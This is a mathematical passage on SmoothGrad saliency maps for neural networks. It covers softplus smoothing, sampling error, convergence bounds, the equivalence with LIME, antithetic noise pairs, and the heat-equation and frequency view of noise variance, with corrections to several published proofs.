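Φ appears in these formulas because the slope of a ReLU is a step, and averaging a step over symmetric noise gives the noise's cumulative distribution function. A different noise distribution gives a different curve. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this to connect SmoothGrad with a cheaper method. They had found that barely visible changes to an image could make its map resemble an arbitrary target. As a defence, they computed the map after replacing every ReLU with a softplus,

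softplus_β(t) = log(1 + e^{βt})/β,

which rounds off the kink, more so for small β. Its slope is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^{−βt}). This replacement needs only one backward pass.

Their theorem concerns a single unit, ReLU(w·x). It states that averaging the unit's gradient over noise with the logistic density

p_β(ε) = β/(e^{βε/2} + e^{−βε/2})²

gives the gradient of softplus_{β/‖w‖}(w·x), which is w/(1 + e^{−βz/‖w‖}). With one input, this follows directly from the logistic distribution function.

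The proof has a gap when there are several inputs. It adds independent logistic noise to each input and then assumes that the noise component along w is also logistic. This would work for Gaussian noise, which has the same distribution in every direction, but a weighted sum of independent logistic variables is logistic only if w has exactly one nonzero entry. If w has many entries of similar size, the sum is close to Gaussian and the factor is close to Φ again. The practical error is small, because logistic and Gaussian distribution functions with the same variance never differ by more than about 0.023.

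The theorem is also easy to fix by changing how the noise is drawn. A logistic variable is a Gaussian whose standard deviation is random, with a known distribution. If we draw one standard deviation from that distribution for each noise vector, and then draw the vector's entries from a Gaussian with that standard deviation, the vector's component along every direction is logistic. The theorem then holds for any w, and a bias only shifts z.

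Dombrowski and colleagues also say that p_β resembles a normal distribution with "variance" log(2)√(2π)/β, or about 1.74/β. This value is actually the standard deviation at which the Gaussian-smoothed ReLU and the softplus are equal at zero. With this standard deviation, the Φ and logistic factors differ by less than 0.014 everywhere, so the two methods are practically interchangeable for a single unit.

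For a whole layer, adding Gaussian noise to the input and replacing ReLU with softplus are interchangeable only if β varies from unit to unit. Input noise with standard deviation σ adds noise with standard deviation σ‖w_j‖ to the pre-activation of unit j, so the matching softplus has β_j ≈ 1.74/(σ‖w_j‖). Using the same softplus for every unit smooths over all pre-activations equally, which matches the effect of input noise only if all the weight vectors have the same length.

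For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues observe only that the two kinds of map look similar. A toy experiment in *SmoothHess* shows that the two kinds of smoothing can give different results. The experiment used a six-layer ReLU network trained to memorise a function of two inputs whose mixed second derivative was 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, the four values average 2.5. Gaussian smoothing gave about 2.5 at all but the smallest noise levels, while the softplus network did so only in a narrow range of β. However, second derivatives are more sensitive to the type of smoothing than the gradient is.

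### Why a second layer destroys the formula

The one-layer formula works because each unit switches on or off at a single flat boundary and the noise in its input is Gaussian. Neither is true of a second-layer unit. Its input is a sum of ReLU outputs, which are exactly zero whenever their units are off, so the noise in it is not Gaussian. Its boundary bends wherever a first-layer unit switches. Each path from an input to the score also passes through one unit in each layer, so averaging the gradient requires the probability that both units are on at once.

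The simplest example is f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x)) with one input. The outer ReLU changes nothing because the inner one is never negative, so the smoothed slope at x = 0 is 1/2. Each unit is on with probability 1/2, but multiplying these probabilities gives 1/4, which is wrong because the units always switch together.

For any ReLU network, G_σ(x) is exactly the sum of the gradients of the network's linear pieces, each weighted by the probability that x + ε lands in that piece's region. But a deep network can have a very large number of regions, and the Gaussian probability of a many-sided region has no simple formula.

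Researchers therefore use approximations. Alfadly and colleagues replace the layers before and after one chosen ReLU layer with linear maps, then apply the exact one-layer formula. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) replaces the output of each layer with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. These moments are exact for one layer given a Gaussian input, but not for the whole network. In the double-ReLU example, differentiating the mean score from this method gives a slope of 0.484 at zero, close to the true 0.5. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) also breaks up the average across the network instead of sampling the whole gradient.

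### Networks without biases

Even without a formula for G_σ, we know that a ReLU network of any depth with no biases satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) exactly for every c ≥ 0. Scaling the input by a positive number leaves the sign of every pre-activation unchanged, so the same units stay on. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) proved this property in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, where they removed all additive constants from image denoisers so that the denoisers would work at noise levels absent from training.

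For c > 0, differentiating both sides with respect to x gives c·G(cx) = c·G(x), so the gradient is the same at x and at cx. Now write the noise as σξ, where ξ is standard normal. Then

G_σ(x) = E[G(x + σξ)] = E[G(σ(x/σ + ξ))] = E[G(x/σ + ξ)] = G₁(x/σ).

Without biases, the smoothed gradient depends on x and σ only through x/σ, so doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the input. A nonzero bias breaks this rule even for one unit, because at x = 0 the ratio x/σ is 0 for every σ, but the factor Φ(b/(σ‖w‖)) changes with σ.

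Lowering an image's contrast by multiplying it by 0.3 does not change the plain gradient map of a bias-free network. But if σ is fixed, SmoothGrad's limit for the dimmed image is the map that the original would have with σ 3.3 times as large. Setting σ as a fraction of each image's own range, instead of the range of valid inputs, would remove this discrepancy.

Networks without biases can be good classifiers. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) compares three ImageNet models trained with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50. The scaling rule applies to the logits of such models, including those with max pooling or skip connections, but not to their softmax probabilities, which change when all the logits are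 multiplied by the same factor.

As σ grows, x/σ tends to zero, so the smoothed gradient tends to G₁(0) for every image. The same happens in a deep ReLU network with biases. Scaling the input and all the biases by the same positive factor scales the logit by that factor, so noise of size σ acts like unit noise on a network whose input and biases are divided by σ. As σ grows, the scaled input and biases tend to zero, and the smoothed gradient approaches that of a network with the same weights, no biases and an all-zero input.

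## The error left by a finite number of samples

For a deep network, the smoothed gradient G_σ(x) usually has no closed form, so SmoothGrad estimates it by averaging the gradients at n noisy copies of x. The estimate is right on average for every n, but any single run differs from G_σ(x) by the sampling error Ĝ_n(x) − G_σ(x). The typical size of that error depends on n and on how much the gradient varies across the copies.

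### The standard error

The covariance matrix of a random vector lists the variance of every entry and the covariance of every pair of entries. Covariances of independent vectors add, so the sum of n noisy gradients has covariance n · Cov[G(x + ε)]. Dividing the sum by n divides its covariance by n², which gives

Cov[Ĝ_n(x)] = Cov[G(x + ε)]/n.

If s is the standard deviation of one pixel's derivative over the noisy copies, the standard error for that pixel with n samples is s/√n. This is the standard deviation of the pixel's estimate from one run of SmoothGrad to the next. The formula does not include the number of input values d, which is why a few dozen samples can be useful in a space where even a crude grid would have too many points to evaluate.

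| Samples n | 1 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error as a share of s | 100% | 45% | 22% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% | 3.5% |

Captum's default is 5 samples and PAIR's is 25. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies SmoothGrad to reinforcement-learning agents, uses 20. Doubling the number of samples cuts the standard error by 29%, and quadrupling it cuts the error by half.

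This explains why Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples. Going from 1 sample to 50 lowers the standard error from 100% to 14% of s. Another 20 samples lower it only to 12%, and even infinitely many would remove only the 14% left at 50. Judging a map by how much it changes as samples accumulate makes it seem closer to the limit than it is. A 100-sample map that includes the first 50 samples typically differs from the 50-sample map by 0.10s per pixel, while the 50-sample map is still about 0.14s from the limit.

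The visibility of an error of 0.14s depends on the size of s relative to the brightest parts of the map, so the plateau can come earlier or later for another network. Bansal and colleagues found a more than fivefold gap between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If this reflects a similar gap in s, the ordinary network needs at least 25 times as many samples for the same error.

The n gradients are enough to estimate s. At each pixel, their sample variance divided by n estimates the squared standard error of the average. Another way to estimate the error is to average each half of the sample separately. Half the difference between the two averages has the same standard deviation as the sampling error of the full average.

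All pixels share the same noise vectors, so their errors are usually correlated. For a single ReLU unit with weights w, every noisy gradient is either w or 0, and the SmoothGrad estimate is w times the fraction of noisy copies of the input that activate the unit. Sampling error makes the whole map too bright or too dark but doesn't change its pattern. In a larger network, the error combines many such patterns, so it doesn't necessarily look like random speckle.

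### More noise usually needs more samples

The standard deviation s depends on σ, because wider noise reaches inputs with more varied gradients. The wavy function f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(60x) allows an exact calculation. At x = 0 its noisy gradient is 1 + 3 cos(60ε), and the averages of cosines from the previous section give

s = (3/√2) · (1 − exp(−3600σ²)).

| σ | Smoothed gradient at x = 0 | s | Standard error at n = 50 |
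|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.51 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 2.46 | 1.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 2.12 | 0.30 |

With 50 samples, the error is under 3% of the correct value at σ = 0.01 and 29% at σ = 0.05. Reducing the absolute error at σ = 0.05 to 0.09 takes about 550 samples. Reducing the relative error to its level at σ = 0.01 takes about 6,300, because the smoothed gradient is also smaller at σ = 0.05.

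This complicates the 2017 advice on noise levels. Smilkov and colleagues used 50 samples at every noise level in their grid of gazelle maps. The maps with more noise estimate a different convolution from those with less, and probably estimate it less accurately. A noise level that looks too high at n = 50 might look better at n = 500.

More noise can reduce s. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) has slope 1 between 0 and 0.1 and slope 0 elsewhere. At x = 0 and very small σ, half of the noisy copies fall between 0 and 0.1, so s = 0.5. At σ = 1 only 4% of them do, and s falls to 0.20. But the smoothed gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.04, so the error relative to the smoothed gradient still grows about fivefold.

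### Brightness that comes from sampling error

Positive and negative errors are equally likely for a pixel whose true smoothed gradient is zero. Most maps of photographs show absolute values, though, so both kinds of error make the pixel brighter. With a reasonably large n, the estimate is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s/√n. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the pixel's average displayed brightness is

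(s/√n) · √(2/π) = s√(2/(πn)).

When the map shows absolute values, a pixel whose true value is zero has an average brightness of 0.11s at n = 50, 0.16s at n = 25 and 0.36s at n = 5, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient across noisy samples. This bias mainly brightens the dark parts of the map. A pixel whose true value is one standard error from zero appears about 17% too bright on average, and at two standard errors the excess is below 1%.

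Combining the colour channels adds to this error. Suppose the true red, green and blue derivatives at a pixel are all zero, and their estimates have independent errors of equal size. At n = 50, the largest of the three absolute values averages 0.19s, and their sum, which PAIR's greyscale maps use, averages 0.34s.

The false brightness is proportional to s, so a map made from very few samples partly shows where the derivative fluctuates most. Some false specks remain at any n. In a greyscale map of 224 by 224 pixels with a true value of zero everywhere, about 2,300 pixels would exceed two standard errors however many samples were used, although more samples would make them fainter in absolute terms.

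All this assumes averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value. Sarpong and Commey use a version that takes the absolute value first, so a normally distributed derivative with mean zero would have an expected value of 0.80s in the map, regardless of the number of samples.

### Published bounds

The standard error measures the typical size of the estimate's error. A convergence bound gives a number of samples that guarantees an error below a chosen tolerance τ with a stated probability.

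Agarwal and colleagues give such a bound for SmoothGrad. If the gradient's length never exceeds M, their proposition guarantees that the whole map is within τ of its limit, measured as the length of the error vector, with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ C · (M/τ)² · ln(d/δ).

C is a constant that they leave unspecified, so the bound shows how n scales but cannot give a number for any particular network.

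Their proof does not quite establish this result. It keeps the whole error vector below τ by requiring each of the d entries to be within τ/√d of its limit. But a tolerance √d times smaller needs d times as many samples, and the proposition omits this factor. With it included, the entry-by-entry argument gives about 470 million samples for a colour image with d = 150,528, τ = M/10 and δ = 5%.

Treating the gradient as a whole vector rescues the proposition and even removes the logarithm of d. The average squared length of the error is at most M²/n, so its average length is at most M/√n. Replacing one of the n gradients moves the average by no more than 2M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity can stray from its mean when no single draw has much influence, then shows that

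n ≥ (M/τ)² · (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²

is enough. For the same τ and δ this is about 1,200 samples, in any dimension. It may still be a weak guarantee, because M is the steepest slope anywhere and 10% of it could exceed the whole smoothed gradient.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, bound each pixel separately, with all constants given. They use Hoeffding's inequality. If a pixel's value always lies in an interval of width R, then

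n = R² · ln(2/δ)/(2τ²)

samples keep its average within τ of the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. What remains is to find R for each type of map.

For the gradient of a ReLU network, their R is twice the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices. They compare this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start from the score and pass it backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. In the variant LRP-β, inputs that pushed a unit up receive 1 + β times the unit's share between them, and inputs that pushed it down receive −β times the share. With K layers, R is 1 if β = 0 and

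2^(K−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(K−1)

if β is positive. Neither value depends on the size of the weights, which Binder and colleagues present as LRP's main advantage over the gradient. They derive a similar range for a variant called LRP-γ, under a condition on the negative contributions that they did not check in their experiments.

These ranges give guarantees of little practical use. At β = 1, R is about 10^30 for a 50-layer network. At β = 0, R is only 1, but the pixel values then sum to 1, so the average value in a colour image is under 0.00001. Even a tolerance of 0.01, more than a thousand times that average, requires about 18,400 samples at δ = 5%.

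Range-based bounds also don't reflect the effect of σ. The wavy function's gradient lies between −2 and 4 whatever the noise, so Hoeffding's inequality gives about 740 samples for an error below 0.3 with 95% probability. A Gaussian approximation using s gives about 190 at σ = 0.05 and 18 at σ = 0.01.

### Measured convergence

Binder and colleagues also measured convergence directly. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they computed two averages, each from a separate set of 25, 50 or 100 noisy copies, and measured the distance between them. They used noise with a standard deviation of 1 and tested ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and a Swin transformer. They describe the plain gradient maps in this comparison as squared gradients, so the results apply more directly to SmoothGrad-Squared than to SmoothGrad.

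The median distance for the gradient was 447 to 655 times as large as for LRP with β = 0 on ResNet-50, and 14,000 to 21,000 times as large on the Swin transformer. Most of this gap is a difference of units. Multiplying a score by ten multiplies its gradient and the gradient's sampling error by ten without changing the picture. After Binder and colleagues rescaled every averaged map to length 1, the ratio on ResNet-50 was between 2.2 and 3.1 against LRP with β = 0, and between 1.0 and 1.3 against LRP with β = 1. LRP averages therefore usually converged faster, by a modest factor.

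The ratios also rise with the number of samples. If both errors shrank as 1/√n, the ratios would stay constant, as they nearly do when the gradient is multiplied by the input (337, 338 and 338 on ResNet-50). A likely reason for the rise is that squaring the gradients makes rare large ones dominate the average. Most small sets of samples contain none of these large gradients, so the typical error starts out deceptively low and falls slowly.

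Agarwal and colleagues tested much smaller problems, training networks with ten units per hidden layer on data with 2, 11 and 15 features. They compared SmoothGrad with a second estimator of the same limit, and the two agreed by about 100 samples. On the 15-feature company-bankruptcy data, they agreed with fewer samples at a variance of 0.01 than at 0.1 or 1, in line with the effect of σ on s. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that far fewer samples suffice than their theory predicts, but the theory gives no number without a value for C. The networks also used the ELU, an activation function with a gentler bend than the ReLU, so the results are weak evidence of how many samples an ImageNet classifier needs.

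### SmoothGrad and LIME

The second estimator in those tests was a form of LIME, a popular method that explains a network without using its internals. LIME perturbs the input, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal and colleagues define a continuous version, C-LIME, which draws Gaussian perturbations, weights them equally and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares, with no penalty for complexity. The fitted slopes are the explanation.

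They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected explanation if they use the same Gaussian noise. With infinitely many samples, least squares chooses the slopes w and intercept b that minimise E[(f(x + ε) − b − w·ε)²]. The noise entries are uncorrelated and have variance σ², so setting the derivatives to zero gives

w_i = Cov(f(x + ε), ε_i)/σ².

By Stein's identity, this is the expected gradient. The result also holds for noise with correlated entries, with the inverse of the noise covariance matrix in place of 1/σ². Adding a squared penalty λ‖w‖² to the fit multiplies the whole map by σ²/(σ² + λ), so the ratios between pixels stay the same.

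The theorem needs a condition that Agarwal and colleagues leave out. They state it for any function, and the lemma behind it requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite expectations. A step function meets this requirement, but Stein's identity fails for it. The equivalence therefore fails for decision trees, to which people often apply LIME, though it holds for ReLU networks.

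Agarwal and colleagues also state that the shared limit differs between nearby inputs by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between them. This constant is too small. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient has length M = 1, and the smoothed gradient 2Φ(x/σ) − 1 has a slope of about 0.80/σ at zero, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.5/σ. The proof loses a factor of two when it replaces the integral of |p − q|, for densities p and q, with their total variation distance, which is half that integral. The best possible constant is √(2/π) · M/σ, which |x| attains.

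Even the corrected bound applies only in the limit of infinitely many samples. If the noise vectors stay fixed as x changes, the SmoothGrad estimate for a ReLU network still jumps, although each jump is only 1/n the size of the corresponding jump in the raw gradient. If every input gets fresh noise, the estimates at two neighbouring inputs also differ because each has its own sampling error. Agarwal and colleagues compared the maps of test inputs with those of ten close neighbours. The largest difference shrank towards zero as n grew, levelling off at around 200 samples for SmoothGrad, which means that much of the instability at small n was sampling error.

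### Gradients or scores

Two methods with the same limit can need very different numbers of samples. C-LIME fits d slopes and an intercept, so it needs at least d + 1 samples for a unique fit. For the colour image, that means at least 150,529 evaluations of the network.

The score-based formula from Stein's identity averages f(x + ε)ε/σ². It works with any n but is noisy in high dimensions. If the score is linear with weights w, and f(x) is first subtracted from every score, one sample is (w·ε)ε/σ², and the variances of its d entries add up to (d + 1)‖w‖². The typical error after n samples is then √((d + 1)/n) times the length of the true gradient. With d around 150,000, getting the error down to 10% takes about 15 million samples, while SmoothGrad is exact after one sample on the same linear score. If f(x) is not subtracted, the variance of every entry grows by another f(x)²/σ².

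Agarwal and colleagues' bound for C-LIME has a similar extra factor of d. The bound also grows without limit as σ approaches zero, but in their experiments C-LIME converged faster at small σ. They suspect that their worst-case analysis causes this mismatch. For a differentiable score they are right, because the score becomes closer to linear as the neighbourhood shrinks, and least squares fits a linear function exactly.

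Scores can work better when there are few inputs. The next table compares one sample of each kind for the wavy function at x = 0, where f(x) is zero and so doesn't need to be subtracted.

| σ | s from gradients | s from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 4.37 |
| 0.05 | 2.12 | 1.43 |

At σ = 0.05 the gradient swings between −2 and 4, but the wave changes the score by at most 0.05. A fast, shallow wave is magnified by differentiation, which the score-based estimate avoids. In an image network the factor of d usually outweighs this benefit, so gradients are the sensible choice whenever they are available.

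### Pairs of opposite noise

One way to reduce sampling error with little extra computation is to use each noise vector twice, once as x + ε and once as x − ε. Statisticians call these antithetic pairs. Both inputs have the right distribution, so the average still converges to the same limit.

The gradient around x is the sum of an even part, which is the same for ε and −ε, and an odd part, which changes sign. Averaging the two gradients in a pair cancels the odd part and leaves the even part. For one pixel, the variances of the two parts, V_even and V_odd, add up to s². With n gradients in n/2 pairs, the variance of the estimate is 2V_even/n instead of (V_even + V_odd)/n, so pairing helps if V_odd is larger than V_even. At best, when V_even is zero, it removes the sampling error, and at worst, when V_odd is zero, it doubles the variance.

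Both extremes occur with the wavy function. At x = π/120 the noisy gradient is 1 − 3 sin(60ε). Its varying part is odd, so the average over a single pair is exactly 1, the correct value for every σ. At x = 0 the varying part is 3 cos(60ε), which is even, so both members of a pair have the same gradient and half of the computation is wasted. At σ = 0.05, this raises the standard error with 50 gradients from 0.30 to 0.42.

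Pairing each noise sample with its negative always lowers the error for a single ReLU unit, because noise that raises the unit's input in one copy lowers it in the other. If the unit lies exactly on its boundary, it is on in one copy and off in the other, so every pair averages to the correct factor of 1/2. With a pre-activation of 0.1, weights of length 1 and σ = 0.2, pairing lowers the standard error by 26%. At σ = 0.05 the reduction is only about 1%, because the unit rarely switches off in either copy.

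A network combines many units, and their even parts can add up, so pairing is not guaranteed to reduce the variance. It is worthwhile if twice the variance of the pair averages is lower than the variance of the individual gradients, which is easy to check.

Sharing noise also makes comparisons between maps more precise. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the first entry of the smoothed map at σ = 1 is 0.540 for image A and 0.460 for image B. With 50 fresh noise vectors for each image, the standard error of the difference is 0.10, which is larger than the difference of 0.08. Using the same 50 vectors for both images reduces the standard error to 0.04, because most noise vectors leave the unit in the same state for both. The same method applies to comparisons between two classes or two networks.

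### Smoothing without sampling the whole gradient

Hill and colleagues observe that each SmoothGrad sample takes enough computation to keep people from using many. They propose an alternative, SmoothDiff. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the layers' Jacobians, where a layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A linear layer has the same Jacobian at every input, so adding noise to the input doesn't change it. SmoothDiff therefore smooths only the non-linear layers, using the expected values of their Jacobians. Hill and colleagues report that it is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad.

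A hundredfold speedup corresponds to a smaller gain in accuracy, because SmoothGrad's standard error would fall only tenfold with a hundred times as many samples. The comparison therefore depends on the error that the decomposition introduces.

Multiplying the expected Jacobians of successive layers avoids the random error of sampling but introduces a bias. The expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values only if the factors are uncorrelated, and these Jacobians are correlated because the layers respond to the same noise. The double ReLU from the previous section is the extreme case. The bias is the same in every run, and extra computation does not reduce it.

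Suppose a path through the network passes through two units that are each on half the time. If their states have correlation ρ, the path is open with probability 1/4 + ρ/4, while multiplying the averages gives 1/4.

| Correlation ρ between the units | Bias from multiplying averages | Samples with the same standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | about 320 |

Four samples are as accurate as the decomposition when the units always switch together, but sampling needs hundreds of gradients to match it when they are nearly independent. A real map is the sum of a huge number of paths with different signs, whose biases may cancel or accumulate. Determining which method is closer to G_σ for a given network therefore requires comparing both with a very large sample.

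*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids repeated noisy evaluations, by using a closed formula to soften the network's hard on-off switching. Its method, Semantic Pullbacks, is designed to find meaningful directions in the input, not to compute the Gaussian convolution, so its distance from G_σ is not an error in the same sense. The paper also combines the method with noise averaging, and this version, SmoothPullback, does have sampling error.

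## What the noise variance does to the limit

*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the standard deviation σ determines which smoothed gradient SmoothGrad estimates. Gaussian convolution obeys the heat equation, which describes exactly how the smoothed gradient depends on σ.

### The heat equation

Write v = σ² for the variance of the noise. The noise density is then

p(u) = (2πv)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖u‖²/(2v)),

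and its rate of change with v is

∂p/∂v = p · (‖u‖²/(2v²) − d/(2v)).

The Laplacian of a function, written Δ, is the sum of its second derivatives with respect to each of the d inputs. For the noise density it comes to

Δp = p · (‖u‖²/v² − d/v),

which is exactly twice the rate of change. The smoothed gradient G_σ(x) is the integral of G(y)p(y − x) over all y, so x and v appear only inside the density. Both kinds of derivative therefore act on the density alone, and

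∂G_σ/∂(σ²) = ½ΔG_σ.

This is the heat equation, with variance in place of time. Each entry of the gradient field acts as a temperature, with a value at every possible image. The Laplacian is negative where a value is above the average of its surroundings and positive where it is below, so increasing the variance lowers peaks and raises valleys. The equation holds for every σ above zero, even if G has many jumps, as it does in a ReLU network, because only the Gaussian is differentiated.

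We can check this with the wavy function from earlier, whose smoothed gradient is 1 + 3 exp(−1800σ²) cos(60x). Differentiating with respect to σ² multiplies the cosine term by −1800, and so does taking half the second derivative in x, since −3600/2 = −1800.

As σ grows, the maximum of a smoothed gradient entry over all inputs never increases, and its minimum never decreases. At a single image, however, a dark pixel can brighten at a moderate noise level, when the average takes in a nearby peak in the gradient, and fade at a higher one, when that peak is spread more widely. For example, the earlier function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) has slope 1 only between 0 and 0.1. At x = −0.1, its plain gradient is 0, but its smoothed gradient is 0.16 at σ = 0.15 and 0.04 at σ = 1.

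Because variance is σ², the same increase in σ adds more variance when σ is already large. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 21 times as much variance as raising it from 0 to 0.01, which matters when comparing neighbouring maps in a grid of noise levels.

### Smoothing twice

The sum of two independent Gaussian vectors is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Smoothing G_σ again with standard deviation τ therefore gives the same result as smoothing G once with standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). For example, smoothing with 0.15 and then 0.20 is the same as smoothing once with 0.25. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* uses this rule in reverse, getting from σ to a larger τ by smoothing again with √(τ² − σ²).

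The rule also covers photographs that already contain Gaussian sensor noise. If that noise has standard deviation 0.05 and SmoothGrad adds noise with standard deviation 0.15, averaging the limits over many such photographs of one scene gives the clean image's limit at σ = 0.158, so mild sensor noise has little effect on the average map.

Going back to a smaller σ is much harder. At σ = 0.05, the wave in the example above has shrunk by a factor of about 90, so undoing the smoothing would multiply the wave and any sampling error in it by the same factor.

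### Which frequencies survive

Fourier analysis describes a function as a sum of waves, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). The vector ω contains one angular frequency for each input value, and the wave repeats every 2π/‖ω‖ along the direction of ω. Since ω·ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖ω‖, the calculation for the wavy function carries over to any number of inputs. Smoothing multiplies each wave by

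exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2).

Differentiation has the opposite tendency. The gradient of a·sin(ω·x) is aω·cos(ω·x), so a wave of height a in the score becomes a wave of height a‖ω‖ in the gradient. After smoothing, its height is

a‖ω‖ · exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2).

The table applies this to three waves that each have height 1 in the score.

| σ | ‖ω‖ = 2 | ‖ω‖ = 20 | ‖ω‖ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 2 | 20 | 200 |
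| 0.005 | 2.00 | 19.9 | 121 |
| 0.05 | 1.99 | 12.1 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

All three waves contribute equally to the score, but the fastest dominates the plain gradient. At σ = 0.05 the middle wave dominates, and at σ = 0.5 only the slowest remains. In general, the product of the two factors is largest at ‖ω‖ = 1/σ, a wavelength of about 6.3σ.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this combination as a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. That is right for the step from the score to the smoothed gradient. Compared with the plain gradient, though, smoothing only weakens waves, so the slow wave in the table never grows. It seems to emerge because the faster waves vanish and the display rescales the brightness of what is left.

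They also prove that any perturbation suppresses high frequencies, assuming that the noise has a density. Without a density, this can fail. Noise that is either δ or −δ with equal probability multiplies a wave of frequency ω by cos(δω), which does not die away as ω grows. Uniform noise between −a and a has a density, and its factor sin(aω)/(aω) dies away, but slowly, and is negative when aω lies between π and 2π. Only some kinds of noise have a factor that, like the Gaussian's, is always positive and falls steadily.

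### Frequencies across inputs, not across the picture

A high frequency here means that the derivative changes quickly as the photograph changes, for instance as one pixel gets brighter. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against confusing this with a map that alternates between neighbouring pixels. The earlier linear score with alternating weights keeps its grainy map at every σ because its gradient is the same for every photograph.

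The two kinds of frequency may still increase together in practice. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that they do for trained networks when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. According to their theorem, the more very fast variation a network's score has over pixel values, the grainier its gradient map is. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends. Sharper bends gave grainier maps on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

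This makes it plausible that a larger σ also tends to remove grain from the picture, but the evidence is indirect because that comparison changed the networks, not the noise. The linear score shows that the link cannot hold for every network and depends on what training on images tends to produce.

### The series for small variance

When the gradient field has enough derivatives, a Taylor expansion shows how smoothing starts. Expand G(x + ε) in powers of the noise and take the average. Odd powers vanish because the noise is symmetric. Among the second-order terms, E[ε_iε_j] is σ² if i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the Laplacian survives. Continuing in this way gives

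G_σ = G + (σ²/2)ΔG + (σ⁴/8)Δ²G + …

where Δ² means applying the Laplacian twice.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) derived this series in a different notation in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* and reached the surprising conclusion that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They reasoned that if it did, the formula should contain a term for the smoothing of the saliency map, but they found only the plain gradient and a series of higher derivatives.

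Adding up their series shows why this doesn't follow. Each of their terms belongs to a list of even numbers s₁, …, s_d, which give how many times to differentiate G with respect to each input. The term is

[DˢG/(s₁!⋯s_d!)] · ∏ s_m! σ^(s_m) / (2^(s_m/2) (s_m/2)!),

where DˢG is that derivative and the product runs over all d inputs. The factorials of the s_m cancel. Now write s_m = 2k_m and collect all terms in which the k_m add up to p. Together they are

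(σ²/2)^p · Σ D^(2k)G/(k₁!⋯k_d!).

The multinomial theorem, which expands (a₁ + … + a_d)^p, turns the sum into Δ^pG/p!. The whole series is therefore

G + (σ²Δ/2)G + (σ²Δ/2)²G/2! + … = exp(σ²Δ/2)G.

The series exp(σ²Δ/2)G is the formal solution of the heat equation that starts from G. The Laplacian Δ multiplies a wave of frequency ω by −‖ω‖², so exp(σ²Δ/2) multiplies it by exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2), just as the Gaussian convolution does. Only the sum of all the terms represents the smoothing.

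The wavy function at x = 0 shows how misleading the separate terms can be.

| Terms included | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 4 |
| Up to σ² | 3.460 | −9.5 |
| Up to σ⁴ | 3.509 | 20.9 |
| Up to σ⁶ | 3.506 | −24.7 |
| Full series | 3.506 | 1.03 |

At σ = 0.01, the first correction accounts for nearly all the smoothing. At σ = 0.05, the partial sums swing widely before settling on 1.03, even though the smoothed gradient is much flatter than the original. Seo and colleagues note that computing such a series directly is intractable for an image network, a problem that sampling avoids.

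### Where the series fails for ReLU networks

The expansion requires derivatives that a ReLU network doesn't have. The network's gradient is constant within each linear piece, so ΔG, Δ²G and all later terms are zero almost everywhere. The series then reduces to the plain gradient, which implies that noise has no effect.

The convolution changes with σ even though every correction term in the series is zero. For a single unit with a weight vector of length 1 and a pre-activation of 0.1, the series keeps the factor in front of the weights at 1 for every σ, but the true factor is 0.691 at σ = 0.2. The whole difference comes from noise that carries the input across the boundary, and derivatives at the starting point contain no information about the boundary. Such crossings are extremely rare for very small σ. At σ = 0.02, the factor is only about 3 in 10 million below 1. This shortfall vanishes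 faster than any power of σ as σ shrinks, so it adds no terms to the series.

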